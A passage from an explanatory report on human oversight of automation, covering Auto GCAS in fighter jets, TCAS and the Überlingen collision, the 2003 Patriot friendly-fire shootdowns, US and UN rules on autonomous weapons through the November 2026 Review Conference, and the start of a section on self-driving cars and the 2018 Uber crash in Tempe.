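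- It gives a late abort and a missed abort the same cost. A pilot who realises that she has passed V1 can continue, as the rule requires, and may land safely.
- It ignores what else the pilot might know, such as having seen a flock of birds just before the alarm.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss standards other than expected cost. An airline might, for instance, accept more needless aborts on average to make the worst accidents less likely.

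Many aviation researchers object on principle that a human operator must always have final authority over automation, including over when it takes control. Inagaki thinks the principle is reasonable but doubts that it holds in every situation. He cites William Rouse, who argued in 1988 that someone with enough time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably have done the task without it. Some laboratory work supports Inagaki's doubt. In 1993, Harris and colleagues found that tired participants were less likely to switch on automation when they should. In 1994, they found that when workload rose suddenly, letting people switch it on themselves could be less beneficial than having the computer do it. Other experiments favoured human control of the switch, so these findings apply mainly to sudden or exhausting demands.

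### A machine that watches the pilot

Rouse's argument is even stronger for fighter pilots avoiding the ground, because a pilot who has lost consciousness cannot ask for help. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain and make a pilot black out. A conscious pilot may lose track of which way is up, or concentrate so hard on a target that he does not notice the ground. In each case he can fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, which aviators call controlled flight into terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites Air Force statistics in which these accidents account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of deaths among F-16 pilots.

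The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, entered service on the F-16 in 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA. The software uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If a collision is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot doesn't have to do anything but can override the system.

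This reverses the division of work in most of the experiments on supervision, because the pilot does the task and the machine monitors him for failures. Hobbs and Li call this kind of design run time assurance. A simple monitor that engineers fully understand checks the output of a controller they cannot fully verify, and steps in when that output would be unsafe. The controller might be a neural network, a program that learns from examples and is hard to inspect, but in Auto GCAS it is the pilot. The Auto GCAS monitor contains no machine learning.

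Reversing the roles suits both the computer and the pilot. The computer can check the aircraft's path throughout a flight without the boredom that affects human monitors. The pilot keeps flying by hand, and so avoids the loss of awareness and skill that affects people who only supervise.

The pilot controls the ordinary flying directly. For the emergency recovery, he is on the loop while conscious, because he can pull up first or override the system, and out of the loop if he has blacked out. Inagaki puts the system at level 6 on the ten-level scale, which allows a limited time for a veto. In the version he describes, the computer first gives a "pull-up" warning and does not step in if the pilot responds with a hard enough manoeuvre.

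That time can be very short. Fighter Sweep, a website for aviation enthusiasts, describes a student pilot whose F-16 was diving at 652 knots when the system began its recovery at 8,760 feet. From 17,000 feet, a jet in that situation reaches the ground in about 15 seconds, and most blackouts can last far longer.

### Why the system acts so late

According to Hobbs and Li, the designers of Auto GCAS ranked its requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". When requirements conflict, the higher-ranked one takes priority, even over preventing collisions, which is the system's purpose. "Do no harm" comes first because a system that can seize the controls could itself cause a crash, for example by acting on faulty data. Auto GCAS therefore runs hardware and software checks to ensure that a requested manoeuvre is safe. "Do not interfere" comes second because fighter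 pilots often fly low and steeply on purpose, and a system that pulled up every time would make their missions impossible.

To avoid interfering, Auto GCAS acts only after a pilot would have pulled up himself. Waiting also makes it more likely that the emergency is real when the system acts, because the pilot's inaction is evidence that something is wrong with him. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a jet heads towards the ground on 100 occasions. On 99 of them the pilot is alert and about to pull up, and on one he has blacked out. A computer that took over early would interfere 99 times to save one pilot. If it waited until 98 of the alert pilots had pulled up, only two cases would remain, one of them a real emergency. In the model of the take-off decision, waiting would have raised p from 0.01 to 0.5.

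The delay also uses up height, so it is only possible because the computer can react at once and the aircraft can pull up hard. Waiting would be much less informative during a take-off, because a pilot who hasn't touched the throttles may be hesitating or may have correctly judged that the alarm is false. The aircraft would also be using up runway during the wait.

Engineers call an unnecessary intervention a nuisance activation. Nuisance activations affect safety as well as convenience, because pilots tend to turn off a system that annoys them. Hobbs and Li cite a study in which one pilot said that a single mistake by the automation would probably lead pilots to switch it off. That is one pilot's prediction, but it fits a broader pattern Hobbs and Li describe, in which people first assume that automation is perfect and then quickly lose trust when it makes an error. Putting "do not interfere"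 above "prevent collisions" may therefore prevent more collisions overall, because pilots are more likely to leave the system on.

What counts as a nuisance varies with the mission, so Hobbs and Li recommend that users be able to adjust how much risk such a system tolerates. They also credit the simplicity of the recovery. It is always the same roll and pull, so a pilot who feels it begin knows what the aircraft is doing and will do next. Pilots tend to view a system more favourably when they see it behave as its makers described.

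Pilots seem to have liked the system. The writer at Fighter Sweep interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and had not met one who disliked it. This was an informal survey by an enthusiast, and pilots who knew people who had died in such crashes had strong reason to welcome the system. Air Force Reserve Command reports that the 416th Flight Test Squadron, one of the units that tested it, lost Major Aaron George in such a crash in 2001. The photographer Judson Brohmer died with him. Their jet did not have Auto GCAS, and the squadron's commander later said that an automatic pull-up could have saved them.

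### Counting the pilots saved

Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest published count. Lockheed Martin's head in Israel cited these numbers, qualified with "at least", when she announced a contract to install the system on Israeli jets, as reported in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Hobbs and Li gave the same numbers in 2023. Either the system has saved very few F-16 pilots since then or nobody has updated the public figure.

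What counts as a save is partly a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the system. The clearest cases are those where the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two in 2020, both over the Nevada Test and Training Range. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in January and at about 4,000 feet in July. Both pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped complete the recovery.

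Saves are less certain for the F-22, a stealth fighter whose version of Auto GCAS works differently from the F-16's. According to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the Air Force Safety Center counts three F-22 incidents as saves, while Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, counts only one as definite and attributes that figure to guidance from the Department of Defense.

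A count of saves also leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent and occasions when it pulled up needlessly. Air Combat Command reports that the Air Force's tests, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. By the usual statistical standard, that record is still compatible with a failure rate of nearly two in a thousand pull-ups. The tests show that the manoeuvre works when test pilots provoke it, but not how often it would begin unnecessarily in normal service. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes, but this is an estimate from one of the system's developers.

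Even with these gaps, the evidence is strong for a safety device. Several pilots who lost consciousness would almost certainly have died without Auto GCAS, and the published reports describe no crash caused by the system. It also compares well with leaving the decision to the pilot, since the pilots it was built to save were unable to make it.

### Warnings that leave the manoeuvre to the crew

A cheaper option is to warn the pilot and let him respond. The US Navy's Super Hornet fighters already had a system that alerted pilots to approaching terrain but did not move the controls. In its budget request for 2026, the Navy said that an automatic system "could have prevented multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades", according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). The Navy was asking for money, so it had a reason to make the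 strongest case it could. Its reasoning is still sound, because a warning is useless to a pilot who cannot hear it. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy now plans to begin installing Auto GCAS on its Super Hornets and on the Growler, a related aircraft. The Navy has also developed a similar system for older Hornets, after losing several between 2010 and 2016. NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, says that the Marine Corps pushed for it after seeing Auto GCAS save F-16 pilots.

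Auto GCAS is hard to fit to some aircraft. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural work and a special flight computer. Taiwan asked for faster installation after losing one of these jets at night. The system might not have helped, because the pilot had reported a computer fault that hid his altitude and flight path, and he radioed that he was ejecting.

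A warning can fail even when the crew respond at once. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, in Colombia, began to climb as soon as their ground-proximity alarm sounded. But they forgot to retract the speed brakes, panels that slow the aircraft down, which they had extended earlier, and the aircraft hit a mountain. Inagaki argues that the crash could have been avoided if the aircraft had retracted the brakes automatically when the pilots applied full thrust, and that it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting both at once. This automatic authority would have been very limited, because the crew would still have decided to climb and the machine would have corrected only a brake setting that contradicted their decision.

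When two airliners are at risk of colliding, the crew traditionally makes the avoiding manoeuvre. The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tracks nearby aircraft and, if it predicts a collision, issues an instruction such as "climb, climb, climb". The pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds. In 2003, Inagaki described TCAS as unable to move the controls itself. He puts it at level 4, where the computer suggests one action and a person decides whether to take it, so the pilots are in the loop.

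In July 2002 this arrangement failed over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at the same height. An air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later their TCAS issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued an instruction to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing everyone on board.

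The Tupolev's crew had conflicting instructions from the controller and TCAS, and the guidance at the time did not make it clear enough which should prevail. TCAS had better information about the most important fact, which was what each aircraft was being advised to do. The two TCAS units had coordinated their advice so that one aircraft would climb and the other descend, and the controller could not see either unit's advice. Coordinated advice works only if both crews follow it. A crew that follows someone else's judgement instead, however sensible it seems, can move into the path of an aircraft that is following TCAS.

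Under international rules, pilots must now follow a TCAS instruction even when it conflicts with one from air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The pilot is still in the loop, because the aircraft does not move until she acts, but her role is very different. She might once have weighed the TCAS instruction against the controller's, but her main job now is to carry out the TCAS instruction promptly and refuse only when she has a strong reason to think it is dangerous.

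Although pilots should nearly always obey TCAS, there are reasons to let them fly the manoeuvre instead of the machine. TCAS sometimes gives unnecessary instructions, and a pilot who is certain that one is wrong can decline it. Five seconds is also usually enough for two airline pilots to respond, and they rarely experience the forces that make fighter pilots black out. Automatic avoidance is harder with aircraft than with terrain, but not impossible. Hills stay where the map shows them and pulling up is nearly always the right response, whereas another aircraft can turn or climb, and its pilot may ignore TCAS. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed an automatic system for avoiding collisions between fighters and combined it with Auto GCAS.

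Automatic authority also creates a risk that the person and the machine may work against each other at the controls. In 1994, the pilot of an Airbus A300-600R approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the autopilot's go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. He tried to continue the landing without properly cancelling the mode. The autopilot corrected for his push on the controls as if it were a disturbance, commanding a stronger climb. He pushed harder, and the aircraft crashed. Auto GCAS reduces this risk because it acts only briefly, gives way to a pilot who pulls up hard and can be overridden.

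A subtler risk is that pilots who trust the system will come to depend on it, perhaps by flying lower or pulling up later than they otherwise would. Inagaki raises this question about any automation that can take over. Auto GCAS may discourage such dependence by activating late, since a pilot who waits for it will come frighteningly close to the ground. The published counts of saves can't show whether pilots depend on the system, because they would include any pilot who got into danger by relying on it.

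Auto GCAS has advantages that other fast decisions lack. It has a reliable map of the hazard and one recovery manoeuvre that nearly always works, and it can infer something from a pilot's failure to respond. A mistake also usually does little harm, because the pilot can resume what he was doing after a needless pull-up. In air defence, a computer may have just as few seconds to act, but a missile strike on the wrong aircraft cannot be undone.

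## Air defence and autonomous weapons: the Patriot shootdowns and the rules under negotiation

The Patriot, a US ground-based missile system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three airmen. In a third incident, an American jet fired at a Patriot.

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by features such as speed, height and path. The classes include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own signal. The crew watch the results on screens and can switch between two modes. In semi-automatic mode they are in the loop, because the computer recommends a launch and a person has to order it. In automatic mode they are on the loop, because the computer launches unless a person stops it.

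### Three incidents in the spring of 2003

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew nearby watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of its inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The crew sent an electronic query, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They believed a missile was heading for their radar, so they fired in self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

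The crew lacked several pieces of information that could have saved the aircraft. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. Coalition aircraft also answered a second, unencrypted query, but the battery did not have the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider airspace picture. The crew also did not know how unreliable the computer's classification was. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many types in use around the world, and were so broad that a returning jet could meet them.

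The inquiry found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had taught them to recognise generic threats, not the threats they were likely to face in Iraq or the signs of a false alarm. It also concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew thought they were the target, so waiting would have seemed reckless to them.

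The next day, a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16. The pilot's instruments showed that a radar was tracking him, as an enemy battery's would before firing, and he had seconds to respond. He fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. US Central Command's brief announcement left out the battery's mode and what its crew had seen. The pilot evidently did not know the radar was American, and its lock on him suggests the battery had not recognised him as friendly either.

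On 2 April, a Patriot unit near Karbala detected what looked like a ballistic missile heading towards it. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped to write US policy on autonomous weapons, reconstructs the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The track was false, probably the result of interference between Patriot radars operating close together. The crew had switched on automatic firing but kept their launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing. When the track appeared, the commander ordered the launchers made ready because he wanted to be prepared. With automatic firing on, the system fired at once. The interceptors hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

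Central Command's investigation instead concluded that the Patriot had mistaken the F/A-18 itself for a missile. On either account, the crew saw a ballistic missile where there was none and had no independent sensor that could have revealed the error. The track may have been on the screen for some time, but once the launchers were ready, the crew had effectively no time to veto the launch.

### Why a gate failed and a switch failed

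In the British account of the Tornado shootdown, the crew decided to fire, so they were in the loop. The crew near Karbala was nominally on the loop. Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies automation, however, treats both shootdowns as failures of supervision in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006). Drawing on the Army's review, she reports that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's decision and lacked training for that role.

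Ten seconds and a minute are both very short, but time was only part of the problem. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to question the computer's classification, but no reliable way to check it. Their screen showed the classification and the track on which it was based. A reply to their transponder query would have saved the aircraft, but the lack of one told the crew little, because neither an anti-radiation missile nor a jet with a dead transponder answers.

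The Pentagon's Defense Science Board reviewed the war in *Patriot System Performance* (2005) and blamed the shootdowns on poor performance of the electronic identification system, a lack of shared information about the airspace, and largely automatic operation. Crews had learned to trust the software, which suited the heavy missile attack the Army had prepared for, when they would have no time to examine each track.

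In Iraq, Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some sixty Patriot units. The board estimated that the units had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere. If, purely for illustration, there were five million such observations and the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a threat once in a million, it would have produced five false threats alongside the nine real missiles. About a third of the threats presented to crews would then have been false, despite the low error rate, and nothing on their screens would have shown this.

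John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on the Patriot since its early years, studied the shootdowns for the Army. In *The Human Side of Automation* (2005), he, Anita Mares and Cheryl Giammanco described crews who trusted the system without question and no longer monitored it critically, the same automation bias found in the laboratory. Hawley did not attribute this simply to carelessness, because the Army had automated much of the work and then trained crews as if the rest were easy. Crews practised set drills in which the right response to a threat on the screen was to engage it, and they seldom practised deciding that the screen was wrong.

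Hawley later concluded, in *Patriot Wars* (2017), that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. That explains why it mattered so little whether the crew had to approve a launch or could veto it. In both cases somebody had the authority to prevent the shot but knew almost nothing beyond the computer's output.

### Would the proposed remedies have worked?

Hawley and his colleagues recommended that the Army reconsider what it automates and what it leaves to the crew, and that it train crews to a much higher level of expertise. The Defense Science Board wanted better identification and information sharing and more control for operators, supported by new software, displays and training.

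Training would have helped most in the Tornado case. A crew who knew that the anti-radiation missile class was broad, that Iraq was unlikely to be attacking with such a missile and that friendly jets were landing nearby would have had reason to doubt the label. They might have used part of their minute to see whether the track kept coming. Training would have helped less near Karbala, because someone who knew the system well would have realised that making the launchers ready amounted to an order to fire, but would still have seen a missile track.

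Hawley doubted that the Army's later changes to training went far enough. This kind of expertise takes years to develop, and armies move junior soldiers from job to job.

A working transponder and a full set of codes would probably have saved the Tornado. Better identification would not have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown if the track was false, because there would have been no aircraft at that position to answer an identification signal. If Central Command was right and the track was the F/A-18 itself, better identification could have helped, but only if the computer still sent identification signals to objects it had already labelled as ballistic missiles.

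Data links could have let the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado check what its radar showed against other information, and the British inquiry thought a wider picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the aircraft as friendly. But the other information has to come from a different source. If one radar produces a false track and the network passes it to three headquarters, all three see a missile and appear to confirm one another. Air controllers who had followed the F/A-18 since take-off would have provided an independent check, as would a different type of radar that the interference did not affect.

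The remaining remedy is to run the system in semi-automatic mode. If the unit near Karbala had done so, making the launchers ready would not have fired them. The crew would have had at least a few more seconds, during which the track might have vanished. But requiring a person to approve every launch would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did approve the launch. The rule might also lead to deaths in a real missile salvo, when a crew would have to approve many launches within seconds.

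A more selective change would have been to turn off only the least reliable part of the automation. Ballistic missiles follow a distinctive path and leave little time to respond, so a commander might allow automatic fire against them alone. For tracks that look like anti-radiation missiles, the commander might require confirmation from another sensor, or have the crew switch off the radar and move, at some risk to whatever the battery is protecting. Commanders can make these choices hours before an attack, when they can consult maps, flight schedules and other officers. Most of the human judgement is then exercised in advance, in deciding when the machine may act, and very little in the last minute.

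### How US policy varies the human role

The US Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop. What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and how the military uses it.

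The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon is autonomous, but a person can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. How much approval a new weapon needs depends on its category and on what it will attack.

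| Weapon and use | Treatment under the 2023 directive |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Exempt from the extra senior review. If it loses contact with its operator, it must not select new targets |
| Operator-supervised, defending staffed bases or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks | Exempt if it engages objects, not people |
| Operator-supervised, defending deployed uncrewed vehicles | Exempt if it engages objects, not people |
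| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force such as jamming | Exempt if it acts against objects |
| Other autonomous weapons | Senior officials must approve it before formal development and again before the military fields it |

A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. A saturation attack involves so many incoming weapons that a person could not approve every shot even if each left a little time. The exemption covers both situations because an approval gate may be useless in them. It is also narrow, applying only to the defence of a particular place or vehicle, where the operator knows what she is protecting and an incoming missile looks unlike most other things.

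Even so, the exemption covers almost exactly the situation in which Lieutenant White died, when a supervised weapon was defending soldiers against what seemed to be a missile. The restriction to objects would not have protected him, because it allows the weapon to target an object even if someone turns out to be inside. Exempt weapons still require legal review, testing and training, and the directive calls for displays that operators can readily understand. These requirements address what went wrong in 2003 more directly than the senior review does. Whether a supervisor is a real safeguard in such a system depends on how seriously the services take them.

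The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further instructions from the operator. This requirement resembles the approach diplomats have taken at the United Nations.

### Judgement before the attack

Since 2014, countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate elements of a possible instrument, leaving open whether it would be binding. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a draft after each round of talks.

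The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, records what the experts had provisionally agreed by then. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can fit this description even if a person set the parameters of the target, or if it destroys objects without killing anyone. The experts left room to exclude some types of system later, but the current description seems to cover a Patriot in automatic mode.

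The central requirement is for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the text calls necessary to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then lists measures by which states "should" ensure it:

- People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethical considerations.
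- Those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements it can undertake by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, for example by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
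- It operates inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of this requires anyone to approve each strike. The commander uses her judgement beforehand, in deciding what the weapon may attack, where, for how long and how many times. In this report's terms, she is out of the loop for the individual strike unless she can watch and stop it, yet she may already have decided most of what matters. According to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the chair asked delegates in 2025 whether in some systems people could exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

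A simplified example shows what these limits can do. A commander sends a weapon to search for enemy radar vehicles. Suppose that civilian vehicles which its sensors could confuse with radars turn up at a rate r per square kilometre per hour, that the weapon searches an area A for a time T, and that it wrongly attacks a fraction e of those it meets. The expected number of wrong attacks is then at most:

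r × A × T × e

With r = 0.02, A = 50 square kilometres, T = 4 hours and e = 0.1, the weapon would meet four such vehicles and wrongly attack 0.4 of them on average, or two in every five missions. If the commander halves the area and cuts the time to one hour, the figure falls to 0.05, or one in twenty missions, because the weapon meets fewer vehicles, even though it is no better at recognising radars.

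A limit on the type of target takes effect by changing r and e. Few civilian ships resemble a warship at close range, but many civilian lorries resemble military ones. Unlike this limit, a limit on the number of engagements still works if the commander's other estimates are badly wrong. A weapon restricted to one engagement can make at most one wrong attack, even if civilian traffic is ten times heavier than she thought. Duration also matters because the commander's knowledge of the area becomes less accurate after launch as people move about.

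These limits also make the weapon less effective. It finds fewer real radars when it searches a smaller area for less time, and an enemy who discovers the limits can stay outside them. A commander under pressure may therefore set them too loosely. The approach also assumes that she understands the weapon well enough to choose sensible limits, so the text asks for realistic testing, training and measures against automation bias.

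Such limits would have had mixed results for the Patriot. Restricting its targets to ballistic missiles, or setting a no-fire corridor for returning aircraft, might have saved the Tornado if the limit had applied to the crew as well as the computer. A cap of one engagement would not have saved the F/A-18, because a single mistaken engagement destroyed it. Timely deactivation would not have saved it either, because the launch immediately followed the order to make the launchers ready. Restricting fire to military objects protects civilians but not friendly jets, which are also military objects.

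### What survived in the 2026 report

The experts held their last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. By then the draft no longer contained the limit to military objects. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected to this in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It otherwise supported the July draft and urged states to keep the detail in the measures on judgement and control.

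More changes came in the last two days. In an automatic transcript of the 3 September meeting, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed a paragraph from the draft because delegations could not agree whether to use "shall", which sounded like a treaty, or "should", which might weaken existing duties. Austria's delegate said the paragraph covered manufacturing and other issues. The December text had a similar paragraph, under which states would refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons they could not use lawfully. The chair also moved the paragraphs on the human role to an informal meeting that evening, because delegations regarded them as a package.

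The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, though the formal date is the 4th. The requirement for human control survived, but its wording seems to have changed. In the transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair speaks of "control and human judgement" and of measures that specify how people exercise them. He does not use "context-appropriate", and neither does Turkey's delegate in the transcript of the final day.

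Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the experts cut references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. They also narrowed the requirement from international law in general to the law of armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's list of cuts does not include timely deactivation or the limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements. This suggests that they remained in some form, although the list may not be complete. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, thought that the measures to protect civilians had been weakened, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

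The loss of the predictability and reliability requirements matters even if the limits survived. In the radar hunter example, a commander can choose a sensible area and duration only if she has some idea of e, the rate at which the weapon makes mistakes, and she would get that from reliability testing. The report still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which may partly cover predictability and reliability, though less explicitly.

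The description of the weapons changed too. On the final day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that it now depended on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. He said that the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles the wording of the US directive, means a group that the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system works out which objects belong to it, the system counts as autonomous. For example, an officer who sends a weapon to look for tanks, rather than against a tank column she has located, leaves the choice of targets to the weapon, within limits she has set.

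### Who wants which rules

The ICRC and the campaigners want a binding treaty with stricter limits than the experts agreed on. The ICRC proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful killing, because the law protects wounded, sick and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

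The ICRC wants autonomous weapons that attack objects to be limited to those that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets through their location, purpose or use, any of which can change. If an army carries troops in a civilian bus in the morning and returns it to ordinary passengers by the afternoon, a weapon that received its instructions in the morning could kill those passengers. A tank is unlikely to change in this way. The proposal follows from having commanders make their judgement before the attack, because that judgement is safest when it relies on facts that will still be true when the weapon strikes.

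Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations, with a one-year deadline, on a protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. They argued that militaries were already testing and deploying such systems and that rules would be harder to introduce once the weapons were established. Austria's delegate added that without common rules, differing national interpretations could undermine international law.

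Russia's delegate replied that the law of armed conflict already applies fully to these weapons and that he saw no convincing case for further bans. He agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. That might be true of a weapon that recognises its target more accurately than a frightened soldier, but it would have to be shown for each weapon and setting. The United States, like Russia, prefers national guidelines to a treaty, and it sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

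Turkey joined the consensus with reservations. Its delegate said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey did not think the experts' work should lead to a binding instrument. It also wanted to protect defence research and commercial secrets, and noted that it is not party to a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war.

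The two sides differ less on constant control than their statements suggest. The December text did not require it either, and the ICRC accepted measures under which a commander sets limits and the weapon then selects its own targets within them. The United States already distinguishes weapons that attack people from those that attack objects, although it requires more review of the former, whereas the ICRC wants to ban them. The two sides mainly disagree over whether limits should be obligations that other states can hold a government to, and over who decides when they are strict enough. A state that writes its own rules can fit them to its weapons and loosen them in an emergency, so its opponents and the civilians near its targets have to trust its judgement.

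### The outcome in November 2026

By September, 76 states supported negotiations on a binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's 128 members, a majority. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. But a single objection can block a decision in the convention.

The members met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference. Brazil, Austria and five other states had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

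Magnus Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty and followed the closing hours of the talks, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that supporters gave up one element after another to win over Russia and the United States. A "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

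The conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to Anews, they will develop an instrument on how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and will recommend its legal form in 2028. A binding protocol is still possible. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC, in a statement reported by Anews, regretted a missed opportunity.

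Løvold thinks states that want a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention. Stop Killer Robots had already named the General Assembly as an alternative. A majority there could adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would not bind states that refused to join. Within the convention, those states still take part in the negotiations and can veto the result. For now, how tightly a commander must limit an autonomous weapon depends on the existing law of armed conflict and her government's policy.

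## Self-driving cars: the driver, the fallback driver and the remote assistant

Makers of automated cars also set limits in advance on where and when the car may drive itself. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, usually restrict the car to certain roads, a top speed and some kinds of weather. An autonomous weapon may need nobody while it operates within its limits, but people still have work to do while an automated car is driving, and that work depends on how much the car can handle by itself.

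SAE International, which publishes engineering standards for vehicles, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (a person does all the driving) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a person could). People have very different jobs at levels 2, 3 and 4.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person does | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watches the road constantly and steps in without being told | On the loop |
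| 3 | Does all the driving under certain conditions | Takes over when the car sends a request | Out of the loop until the request, then driving |
| 4 | Does all the driving within its domain, and stops safely if it cannot continue | Nothing inside the car, though a remote assistant may answer questions | Out of the loop for the driving, sometimes in it for a single question |

The levels rank what the car does, not how hard the person's job is. A level 2 driver does less with her hands and feet than someone in an ordinary car, but she needs to watch the road just as closely and has less to do that would hold her attention. A level 3 driver may read or watch a film if she can take over at short notice. A remote assistant may have to advise a car she wasn't looking at a minute earlier.

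### The supervising driver: Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, reconstructs the crash from the car's data and from video taken inside it.

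The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. Uber was aiming for level 4, but the software was still in development, so the operator in the driver's seat had the job of a level 2 driver. Uber's rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

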